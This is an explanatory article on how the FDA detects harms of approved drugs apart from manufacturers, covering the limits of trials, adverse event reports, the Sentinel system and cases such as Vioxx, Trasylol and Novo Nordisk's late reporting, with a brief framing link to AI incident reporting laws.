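# FDA Sentinel and adverse event reports: drug safety data that do not depend on the manufacturer, and what AI incident reporting could learn from them

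## How a regulator learns that an approved drug does harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The company that applies for and holds a drug's approval, usually the manufacturer, is called the drug's sponsor. The sponsor first tests the drug in clinical trials, and the FDA weighs the benefits seen there against the harms. After approval, millions of patients may take a drug that a few thousand volunteers took under supervision, and some of its harms appear only then.

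The FDA has two main ways to learn that an approved drug does harm. One is a database of reports of suspected side effects from patients, clinicians and companies. The other is Sentinel, a network through which the FDA runs its own studies on the records of insurers and health systems. The FDA needs evidence from sources other than the manufacturer because the manufacturer earns money from the drug, and so has a reason to look less hard for harms, report them late or play them down. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, and the developer may hold much of the evidence about an incident.

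### What trials before approval miss

Trials are small compared with the population that later takes the drug. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), gives 1,500 as the usual number of people who should take a drug before approval if it is a long-term treatment for a condition that does not threaten life. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. The FDA may want more people if, for example, animal studies point to late effects or the product is a vaccine for healthy people. For life-threatening diseases it often accepts fewer.

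Such trials can miss rare harms because too few people take part. Suppose that 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. The drug could still cause liver failure in 1 in 1,000 patients. At that rate, each patient has a 99.9% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all 3,000 do is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The chance is higher at lower rates, reaching about 37% at 1 in 3,000. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so the highest rate still compatible with no cases among 3,000 people is about 1 in 1,000. If two million patients later take the drug, that rate means about 2,000 cases of liver failure.

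The general form comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the true rate and n is the number of patients. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is roughly 3/n, hence the name "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people. The paper also advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

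Late harms are harder to see because few trial patients take the drug for long. If none of the 100 patients who take it for a full year has a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100 for its risk, which is a very weak assurance. A one-year trial cannot detect a harm that begins in the second year of treatment.

The same arithmetic applies to subgroups. Trials sometimes exclude the very old, people with other diseases and people who take other medicines, all of whom may use the drug once it is on sale. Trials that do admit them may include only a few. If 150 of 3,000 participants are over 80 and none of them experiences the harm, the true rate in that age group could still be 1 in 50.

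Even when rare events appear in a trial, there may be too few to tell which ones the drug caused and which would have happened anyway, as a 2007 report from the National Academies explained. How worrying a few cases are depends largely on how common the event is without the drug. Aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, is so unusual that even a few well-documented cases are alarming. Heart attacks are much more common, so an increase is harder to detect. Suppose that 1% of a trial's patients would have one within a year without the drug, and that the drug raises the risk by a third. With 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the investigators would expect 20 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among a million users, the same increase means more than 3,000 extra heart attacks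 a year.

Trial design also makes harms harder to detect. Investigators rarely make a harm the main outcome of a trial, so they choose the trial's size and length to demonstrate a benefit (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021, *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*). Some harms also go unrecorded unless somebody asks about them. According to the FDA guidance, routine monitoring tends to underestimate or miss effects on mood, cognitive function and sexual function, for example.

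Regulators often discover a drug's harms after approving it. About a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, according to earlier research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review. The share is higher among cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit. Of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, 36 had a later safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the cancer figure includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings.

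### Who holds the information after approval

Once a drug is on sale, knowledge of its harms lies scattered among several parties, and none of them sees the whole.

| Party | What it knows | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Symptoms, whether they really took the drug, what else they took | A comparison with people who did not take it |
| Clinician | The diagnosis, the patient's history, a suspicion about the cause | Experience beyond their own patients |
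| Hospital | Test results, clinical notes, treatment during the stay | Care that the patient had elsewhere |
| Insurer | Dates of prescriptions, visits and hospital stays for all its members | Most test results, untreated symptoms, drugs bought without insurance |
| Sponsor | Trial data, sales figures, its own studies, reports that patients and clinicians send it | Harms that nobody reports to it |

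The FDA treats no patients, so it has to get information about harm from others. Its oldest source is the spontaneous report, an unprompted report of a suspected side effect. Patients and clinicians can report either to the agency or to the drug's sponsor, which must pass certain reports on (FDA, 2024). For most drugs, the law does not require patients or clinicians to report anything. Qureshi and colleagues note that most of the reports in the FDA's database come from manufacturers.

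These reports describe adverse events, meaning any harmful event after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Examples include a heart attack, an overdose, or a failure of the drug to work. A safety signal is information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm, strong enough to justify checking. Occasionally a single report is nearly enough for the FDA to conclude that a drug causes a harm, for instance when a patient's symptoms stop after the patient stops taking the drug and return when the patient takes it again. More often, reviewers need to know how frequently the harm occurs, which they cannot determine from reports alone.

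Adverse event reports lack a denominator, the number of people exposed to the drug or their time at risk. If one drug has 200 reports of liver failure among ten million users and another has 50 among half a million, the second has five times as many reports per user. FDA reviewers make such comparisons by dividing the number of reports by an estimate of prescriptions dispensed. The FDA warns them not to treat the result as the true rate of harm, because many events go unreported and the report counts and prescription estimates come from different sources.

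Claims data are the records insurers keep to pay for prescriptions, visits and hospital stays. They cover everyone who filled a prescription through the insurer, including the many who came to no harm, so they provide both the cases of harm and the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Electronic health records (EHRs), kept by doctors and hospitals, add test results and clinical notes that claims lack.

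Even a correct rate can mislead because of confounding, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the drug, that affects the outcome. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give insulin as an example. Doctors often prescribe it at a late stage of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin users may have more heart attacks even if insulin causes none. Hammad and colleagues, who worked for the drug companies Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb, add that unmeasured confounding is an especially plausible explanation when the apparent effect is small. This is a fair scientific point, but it also helps any sponsor that wants to dispute an unfavorable study.

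Trials deal with confounding by assigning the drug at random, which tends to make the groups alike. In ordinary care, doctors and patients decide who gets the drug, and analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Confounding can also make a harmful drug look safe. Qureshi and colleagues recall that observational studies of hormone therapy after menopause suggested it did no harm to the heart, but large randomized trials later found more cardiovascular events among the women who took it.

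### What the FDA can do with a finding

The FDA's possible responses range from a few words on a label to the end of sales:

- It can require the sponsor to change the label, the official information for prescribers, by adding a side effect or a warning. It may also alert doctors and the public directly.
- It can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, which stands in a black frame on the label.
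- It can restrict use through a special safety program. Doctors may need particular training before they prescribe the drug, or pharmacists may need proof of a test before they dispense it.
- It can order the sponsor to carry out a further study or trial, a postmarketing requirement (PMR). Before ordering a study, the FDA must find that adverse event reports and Sentinel's standard tools cannot answer the question. Before ordering a trial, it must also find that a study would not be enough.
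- It can suspend or withdraw the approval. A sponsor may also stop selling the drug at the FDA's request.

If the evidence is too thin for any of these, reviewers keep monitoring the drug. The agency often acts in stages. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that most boxed warnings added to antibody drugs after approval followed a milder warning about the same risk by a median of 3.6 years. The FDA can also reverse a decision, as it did when it removed the boxed warnings from Chantix and Zyban, two drugs that help people stop smoking, after a trial compared them with nicotine patches and placebo (Racoosin, 2025). *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports that the leukemia drug ponatinib went off the market in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots and returned two months later, since its benefits outweighed the risk for a narrow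 group of patients.

### Where dependence on the sponsor can enter

Information about a harm has to travel from a patient's body to an official's desk, and a sponsor can influence it at four points.

1. Who observes the harm? If only the sponsor's staff or investigators are in a position to notice it, nobody else can correct what they overlook.
2. Who passes the information on? Whoever does so can delay it, shorten it or leave it out.
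3. Who analyzes it? The analyst chooses the comparison group, the definition of the harm and the period of follow-up, and each choice can make a risk look larger or smaller.
4. Who pays for the channel and controls it? The party with the money or the data can decide which questions anyone gets to ask, and whether the channel survives.

A channel can be independent of the manufacturer at one of these points and dependent on it at another. One example is aprotinin, which Bayer sold as Trasylol to reduce bleeding during heart surgery. In January 2006 the FDA began a safety review after two published studies linked the drug to kidney damage. One of the studies also linked it to heart attack and stroke. On September 21 a committee of outside advisers met in public to discuss the evidence, including Bayer's own worldwide safety review.

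By then Bayer had commissioned another study, in which a contractor, i3 Drug Safety, examined the hospital records of 67,000 patients who had undergone bypass surgery, 30,000 of them treated with Trasylol. FDA's *Aprotinin Injection (marketed as Trasylol)* reports that the preliminary results suggested a higher risk of death, kidney failure, heart failure and stroke among those given Trasylol. The FDA and its advisers did not know about the study when they met. According to the FDA's notice, Bayer told the agency six days later. MM+M's *Bayer suspends two in drug safety investigation* reports that the FDA learned of the study from Alexander Walker, a Harvard professor who had worked on it. Both accounts may be true, and in either case the FDA had no way to find out about the study on its own.

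Bayer gave its explanation in a press release, which the trade site Bionity republished as *Bayer Reports Findings of Trasylol Independent Investigation*. Two employees in Germany had the preliminary results before the meeting. They doubted the methods and sent the contractor written questions on September 18. Having received no reply, they thought it was too early to disclose the results. Bayer called this "a serious error of judgment" and blamed human error for a separate failure to tell the FDA that the study was under way.

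Hospital staff recorded the deaths and kidney failures during ordinary care, independently of Bayer. Every later step depended on the company, which chose and paid the analysts and received their results first. The analysis nevertheless went against Bayer's interest, so there is little reason to think that its money biased the findings. The failure was in passing the results on.

Independence from the manufacturer would not have settled the scientific question either. The FDA cautioned that doctors had chosen who received Trasylol, and that those patients may already have been at higher risk. This is another example of confounding. A randomized Canadian trial, BART, provided stronger evidence. In November 2007, Bayer suspended sales at the FDA's request because of the trial's preliminary results. The fuller results showed a higher risk of death with Trasylol than with two alternative drugs,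 which the FDA described as consistent with the other recent studies.

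## Vioxx and the 2007 law that ordered an independent system

The painkiller rofecoxib, which the US company Merck sold as Vioxx, did much to persuade Congress that the FDA needed its own means of studying harm from drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx mainly blocked the other, COX-2, which promotes inflammation. It earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, according to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), a critical history of the case.

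### The heart attacks in VIGOR

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the approved dose for osteoarthritis. Serious stomach and bowel events were about half as common with Vioxx, but heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group.

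*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article reported the stomach results as the risk with Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, reporting that naproxen users had 0.2 times the risk of Vioxx users. Berman argues that this obscured a nearly fivefold increase in risk among Vioxx users. The article suggested that Vioxx had done no harm and that naproxen had protected the heart by making blood less likely to clot.

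VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show which drug was responsible for the gap in heart attacks. Naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks to account for the whole gap. In February 2001 Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea that it had this effect. There was also a plausible way for Vioxx to cause harm. It inhibited COX-2, which reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots.

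The article also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), calculated in *Expression of Concern* that including them raised the Vioxx group's count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. They cited a memorandum, obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit, as evidence that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three cases four and a half months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks occurred after the trial's cutoff date for cardiovascular events. The FDA had the fuller data, and the editors first learned of the missing cases in 2001 from figures the agency released. The omission therefore misled doctors who read the journal more than the regulator.

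In 2001, FDA safety staff reviewed the agency's available reports of suspected side effects and concluded that they could not establish whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many Vioxx users were older people with arthritis, who have a relatively high rate of heart disease anyway.

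The FDA and Merck then had to agree on new wording for the label, because the agency had no explicit power to order a change. The VIGOR heart findings reached the label in April 2002, 17 months after the article appeared and 14 months after a committee of outside advisers discussed them. Meanwhile, Merck sponsored medical education events where doctors heard that naproxen was protective, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

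### The trial that ended sales

The decisive evidence came from another Merck trial, APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent the return of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Investigators at 108 centers enrolled 2,586 people who had had polyps removed and assigned each of them to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo. Outside specialists reviewed every suspected blood clot without knowing which treatment the person had received.

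*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.19 to 3.11. Because the comparison was with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference.

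On September 30, 2004, about two months before the trial was due to end, Merck stopped it on the advice of its outside safety board and steering committee, and announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx worldwide. Researchers followed the participants for at least a year after treatment stopped, and the count rose to 76 events against 46 (MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*).

Topol wrote that the risk came to light "only by happenstance", which slightly overstates it, since Merck had planned from the start to monitor cardiovascular events in APPROVe. But the trial's main purpose was to find a new use for the drug. Four years after VIGOR, nobody had completed a trial designed mainly to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

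Merck also paid for APPROVe, collected and held the data, and employed five of the paper's twelve authors. The academic investigators had full access to the data, and the outside committees gave some protection against a biased reading. Merck withdrew one of its best-selling drugs because of the result. But the FDA and the public had depended on Merck to run the trial at all.

### What Kaiser Permanente's records showed

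By then David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had found signs of the same risk in records that Merck did not control. He worked with researchers at Vanderbilt University and Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also provides its members' care. Kaiser covered more than six million people in California and kept computer files on their prescriptions, visits, laboratory tests and hospital stays.

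Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, identified 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, of whom only 26,748 had received Vioxx. They found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a heart attack that led to hospital admission or a sudden cardiac death. They matched each case with about four other people from the group of the same age, sex and region, and compared which drugs the cases and their matches were taking on the date of the event.

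This design, a nested case-control study, gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of having taken the drug among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. For uncommon events, it is close to the relative risk. The study mainly compared Vioxx with celecoxib (Celebrex), another COX-2 drug and the most common alternative.

| Current Vioxx use | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio compared with celecoxib | 95% confidence interval |
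|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dose | 68 | 196 | 1.59 | 1.10 to 2.32 |
| 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| More than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |

The interval for the high dose is so wide because the result is based on only 18 Vioxx users. The interval for the standard dose just includes 1, the value for no difference, so that result alone could not rule out chance. However, it was in the same direction as the result of APPROVe, which tested the same dose against a placebo.

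Confounding probably does not explain the difference. Celecoxib users already had more heart disease, and adjusting for this and other factors raised the overall odds ratio from 1.32 to 1.59. Kaiser's files lacked reliable information on smoking and aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a sample of controls and found no significant differences between users of the various drugs. They also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart. Its users had an odds ratio of 1.14 compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers more than 60 days earlier.

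The paper's best-known figure is an estimate that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. It did not come from the Kaiser odds ratios. The researchers combined three things:

- US pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions from 1999 to September 2004, of which 17.6% were for the high dose.
- Merck's trials suggested a relative risk of 5 at the high dose (VIGOR) and 2 at the standard dose (APPROVe).
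- Among comparable patients who did not take Vioxx, earlier studies had found between 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years.

If prescriptions lasted 25 days on average, an assumption that reproduces the published range, total exposure was about 7.3 million person-years, including about 1.3 million at the high dose. The relative risk of 5 at the high dose adds four times the background rate, and the relative risk of 2 at the standard dose adds the background rate once. At a background rate of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, that gives about 41,000 extra cases at the high dose and 48,000 at the standard dose. The higher background rate gives nearly 140,000 extra cases across both doses.

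The estimate depends on the accuracy of those relative risks, and the one from VIGOR had a wide confidence interval, from 1.7 to 20. Bresalier and colleagues saw no clear excess of clot-related events in APPROVe during the first 18 months of treatment. If short-term use were safe, the estimate would be too high, because it assigns the full added risk to every prescription. Graham and colleagues replied that APPROVe had too few events to rule out an early risk. In the Kaiser data, people who had a heart attack on Vioxx had taken it for an average of less than four months.

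Kaiser Permanente and the FDA, through a contract, paid for the study, and neither organization's management had a role in the design or analysis. One author had consulted for Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, and for lawyers suing over Vioxx. Merck had no part in the work, but the study still met resistance, this time inside the FDA. The agency posted a preliminary version on its website in November 2004, and according to the published paper, that version had caused controversy within the agency. The same month, Graham told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

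Kaiser's records covered heart attacks only up to the end of 2001, so evidence independent of Merck existed nearly three years before the company withdrew Vioxx. But the FDA had no routine way to extract it.

### An agency that had to negotiate

The Vioxx withdrawal and disputes over other drugs led Congress to ask GAO how the FDA handled safety after approval. The auditors studied four other drugs in detail and found that the FDA depended heavily on sponsors' cooperation. It could require a study after approval only in special cases, such as drugs approved early for life-threatening illnesses or drugs that needed better instructions for use in children, and otherwise had to ask the sponsor to do one. One FDA epidemiologist described trying for several years to get long-term studies of two eczema creams after reports of cancer in patients who used them.

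Sponsors often failed to finish the studies they agreed to. GAO cited research showing completion rates of 17% in the mid-1980s and 24% between 1991 and 2003. The FDA had little leverage to enforce these promises. It could withdraw a drug's approval but rarely did, and sponsors had made all ten safety withdrawals since 2000 voluntarily.

The agency could not easily replace the missing studies with its own. From 2002 to 2005, it spent less than $1 million a year on its program for outside database studies, while a single long-term safety trial could cost $3 million to $7 million.

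GAO also found a problem that more data would not solve. The Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do about harms found later, while the Office of Drug Safety could only advise it. After a review that began in 2002, the safety staff recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava because of liver damage. When the FDA's outside advisers discussed Arava in March 2003, the division that had approved it did not let the safety staff present their analysis, arguing that some of their cases did not meet the definition of acute liver failure. The division may have been right about those cases, but it was judging criticism of a drug for which it was responsible.

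The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to review the whole drug safety system. The institute's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) similarly concluded that the agency lacked clear enforcement powers and relied on "the prospect of productive negotiations with industry". The institute's committee recommended that Congress let the FDA require studies, label changes and limits on distribution, and fine companies that refused. It also wanted the FDA's safety office to share authority over decisions made after a drug's approval.

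The FDA already had access to large health databases through four contracts, which together covered 23.5 million people. The Institute of Medicine found that the 2006 budget for this work, $1.6 million, was too small to complete even one high-priority study, on the heart risks of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 2004, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had spent $13 million on a similar vaccine program that covered about seven million people. It spent nearly $2 per person covered, compared with about 7 cents for the FDA's drug program.

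The FDA also depended on drug companies for money. The user fees they paid under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) by then supplied more than half the budget of the agency's drug center. The committee thought the conditions attached to these fees favored fast approval over safety, and it preferred that taxpayers fund the new safety work.

### What Congress changed

In September 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which gave the agency much of the authority that the two reports had recommended. The Act created postmarketing requirements for serious risks, which let the FDA order a study or trial after approval if new safety information justified it and the agency's own data were not enough. The sponsor would still carry out and pay for the work, but the FDA could fine a sponsor that failed to do so.

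The Act also set a timetable for changing labels. When the FDA notifies a sponsor of a risk that belongs on the label, the sponsor has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it objects. If it objects, or the FDA disagrees with its wording, the two sides have another 30 days to negotiate, unless the FDA extends the talks. The FDA may then order a change within 15 days. The process can take about two and a half months, compared with more than a year for Vioxx.

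These powers apply once the FDA suspects a harm. The Act also required the agency to build an active surveillance system that would help it find and measure harms by linking health data from several public and private sources. The system was to cover 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

The Kaiser study shows why the number of people covered mattered. Three years of records from six million people included only 68 cases among current Vioxx users, 10 of them at the high dose. With the same pattern of use, a network of 100 million people would have had about 1,100 cases, about 170 of them at the high dose. It could have reached 68 cases in roughly two months.

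More patients would have reduced random error, but not errors in the records themselves. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* (LePendu, Iyer and colleagues, 2012) looked for the link between Vioxx and heart attacks in Stanford records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis. A computer search of doctors' notes found an odds ratio of 2.06. Diagnosis codes alone gave 1.52, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.67. LePendu and colleagues concluded that the codes missed important information, but the coded data included only 16 heart attacks among Vioxx users, so chance could also explain the weaker result. Hospital codes usually record heart attacks well, and earlier checks cited in the Kaiser study found that they captured 94% of them.

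### From pilot to national system

The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 to build the system Congress had ordered. The following year it hired the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, a research center linked to Harvard Medical School and a nonprofit insurer, to lead a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. The institute recruited insurers and health systems, which kept their own patient records and ran the FDA's analyses on them. The pilot met the Act's targets for 2010 and 2012, and the FDA moved to the full Sentinel System in 2016.

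Drug sponsors do not hold Sentinel's records or conduct its analyses, but they help pay for it through user fees. Congress renewed those fees in the same 2007 Act and directed part of the money to drug safety.

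## Spontaneous reports: FAERS and its successor, AEMS

Sentinel can measure a harm, but usually only after someone suspects it. Many of the FDA's suspicions still come from spontaneous reports, the oldest of which date from 1969. From 2012 the agency kept these reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 it began to replace FAERS and several other databases with one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports on drugs and biological products in AEMS on the day it opened, 2.9 million of which involved a death.

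### Two routes to the FDA

Suppose a woman starts a new medicine and three weeks later enters the hospital with liver failure. She or her doctor can report this directly to the FDA through MedWatch. The agency announced the program in 1993, partly to make reporting easier for clinicians, according to Racoosin, a former FDA safety official. They can report online or by mail, fax or telephone. The FDA requires only a patient, a product, an event and a person who reports it. The staff who assess the case would like to know much more, such as when the symptoms began, what other illnesses and medicines the woman had, and whether she improved after stopping the drug.

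The woman or her doctor can instead tell the manufacturer. A call-center contractor may take down the details. The company's safety staff check that the four elements are present, a medical reviewer examines the case, and the company sends it to the FDA. If the event is serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay and disability. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. The company must report such an event even if nobody believes the drug caused it, and must also investigate the case promptly.

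Companies can leave minor events, and serious ones that the label already lists, for a periodic report. These reports are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks for Input on Post-Market Drug Safety Reporting* (2026), a summary of an FDA notice. If the label of the woman's drug already lists liver failure, the company may not report her case to the FDA for months.

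Nearly all reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. About 5% come directly from patients and clinicians through MedWatch, according to Citizen Portal's *How FDA’s Division of Pharmacovigilance tracks drug safety* (2026), an AI-written summary of *Pharmacovigilance in Practice*, a public talk two FDA safety evaluators gave in May 2026. The FDA receives more than 2 million reports a year, so that would be roughly 100,000 direct reports. According to an older figure from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 85% of reports go to drug companies.

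The public AEMS dashboard categorizes reports by the person who made them, attributing 48.8% to health professionals and 48.0% to consumers. These percentages don't show how many reports the FDA received directly, and Lakhan notes that the dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions under health professionals.

Patients and clinicians notice most of the harms, and no company can stop them from reporting to the FDA through MedWatch. But the FDA learns of most cases only after a company has received the report, decided whether it qualifies and written it up, so the channel still depends heavily on manufacturers.

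### Late and missing company reports

Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic measured how often companies missed the 15-day deadline, using more than 1.6 million urgent reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. Of these, 160,383 (9.94%) arrived late, including 40,464 about patients who had died, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). About half of the late reports came within 90 days. But 2.5% of all the reports, some 40,000, took more than 180 days, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*.

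Reports of deaths were more likely to reach the FDA late than other reports. The researchers acknowledged that companies may take longer to verify a death, but noted that the rules give them no extra time to do so. With medical devices, too, most manufacturers' reports arrive on time, and a few companies account for most of the late ones (HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025)).

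A study of delays can count only the reports that eventually arrived. Evidence about the others comes mainly from inspections. FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the US arm of the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, followed an inspection in January and February 2025. The inspectors found cases that had gone astray at several stages between the first telephone call and the FDA:

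- A patient had a disabling stroke while taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs. The patient did not think the drug was responsible, and the company rejected the case for that reason, as its written procedure allowed.
- A caller reported the death of a man who had taken semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic. The company ruled the report invalid because it lacked details identifying the patient. The inspectors found those details in the company's own source documents.
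- A patient reported suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide, at a time when the FDA was already examining such reports. The company's procedure called for medical review by the tenth day. This case waited until the inspectors pointed it out, and reached the FDA 58 days after the company had received it.
- A doctor told a company representative that a patient on semaglutide had become depressed and died by suicide. The company documented no attempt to find out more. It had still not sent the case to the FDA when the agency issued its letter on March 5, 2026.

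The FDA did not accuse Novo Nordisk of deliberately hiding cases, and it did not conclude that semaglutide had caused the deaths. Some of the errors had ordinary causes. The company found in an internal analysis that its rule about unrelated events agreed with regulations abroad but not in the United States. It had also replaced a call-center contractor after noticing problems with the contractor's work. But the company had discovered in April 2024 that staff were rejecting reportable cases, and closed the matter that December without confirming that it had sent all of them to the FDA. Novo Nordisk promised to address the agency's concerns "expeditiously and holistically", according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026).

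The FDA found these cases because it can enter a company's premises and compare the company's files with the reports the FDA received. Companies must keep records of adverse events for ten years, which helps. But inspection is slow. The FDA issued its letter almost 13 months after the inspectors finished, and they had checked only a sample of the company's products. If the doctor had also reported the suicide to MedWatch, the FDA would have known about it without an inspection.

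### How reviewers find a signal

FDA reviewers cannot study 2 million reports a year with equal care, so they prioritize serious, unexpected events. They also keep a list of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious conditions often caused by drugs, such as liver damage and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Racoosin explains that these events deserve attention even when only a few cases are reported. The list leaves out events that are common in the general population.

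For more common events, reviewers can turn to disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of events reported for one drug with the mix reported for others. Suppose that the database holds these reports:

| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| All other drugs | 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the event's share of this drug's reports by its share of other drugs' reports, here 2.0 / 0.4 = 5. If the two shares were equal, the database would contain 8 reports of the event for this drug instead of 40. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

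The calculation uses other reports in place of the missing denominator, so a change in reporting habits also changes the ratio. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean that the drug makes the event five times as likely.

Now suppose that a television program links the drug to the event, and 60 more patients report cases that they would not otherwise have reported. The drug then has 100 reports of the event out of 2,060, a share of 4.9%, and the ratio rises to about 12, even though the drug's risk has not changed. The new confidence interval, about 10 to 15, lies entirely above the old one. Confidence intervals allow for chance but do not correct for changes in why people report.

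Publicity can also hide a signal. If lawsuits over a different side effect, such as a rash, brought in 8,000 extra reports, the original 40 would make up only 0.4% of the drug's 10,000 reports, so the ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear. A drug that doubled the reports of every kind of harm would also have a ratio of 1 for each, because each harm's share of the reports would stay the same.

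The results also depend on how staff classify the events. The FDA codes reports with an international dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, which has separate entries for closely related symptoms. In an example from Racoosin, two of 200 patients had blurred vision, two had a visual disturbance, and one each had double vision, abnormal vision, reduced sharpness of vision and presbyopia. No single term applied to more than 1% of patients, but together the vision disorders affected 4%. An analyst who looked only at the narrow terms could miss the problem, but combining too many terms could hide a specific harm among unrelated complaints.

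Careful users therefore use disproportionality to decide what to examine first. *Drug-specific safety signal prioritization of antibody-drug conjugates in breast cancer* used FAERS to rank possible harms of several cancer drugs, and examined hospital patients separately because hospital records showed how many people had received treatment.

### What distorts the counts

Most harms are never reported to FAERS. Ferric carboxymaltose (Injectafer), an iron infusion, can lower blood phosphate. This was common in randomized trials, yet FAERS received only 1,270 reports of it between 2014 and 2023, according to *Ferric Carboxymaltose (FCM)–Associated Hypophosphatemia (HPP)*. Reports of serious cases rose from 10 in 2014 to 244 in 2023. The increase might reflect wider use of the drug, greater awareness among doctors, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

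Under-reporting does more damage because its rate varies between drugs. Suppose doctors report 10% of the liver failures they see with a new drug and 2% of those they see with an old one. If the two drugs carry the same risk, the new one will still get five times as many reports per user. In *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports*, the FDA official Suranjan De lists time on the market as one of the influences on reporting. This influence complicated the agency's interpretation of bleeding reports about dabigatran, a blood thinner that was then new.

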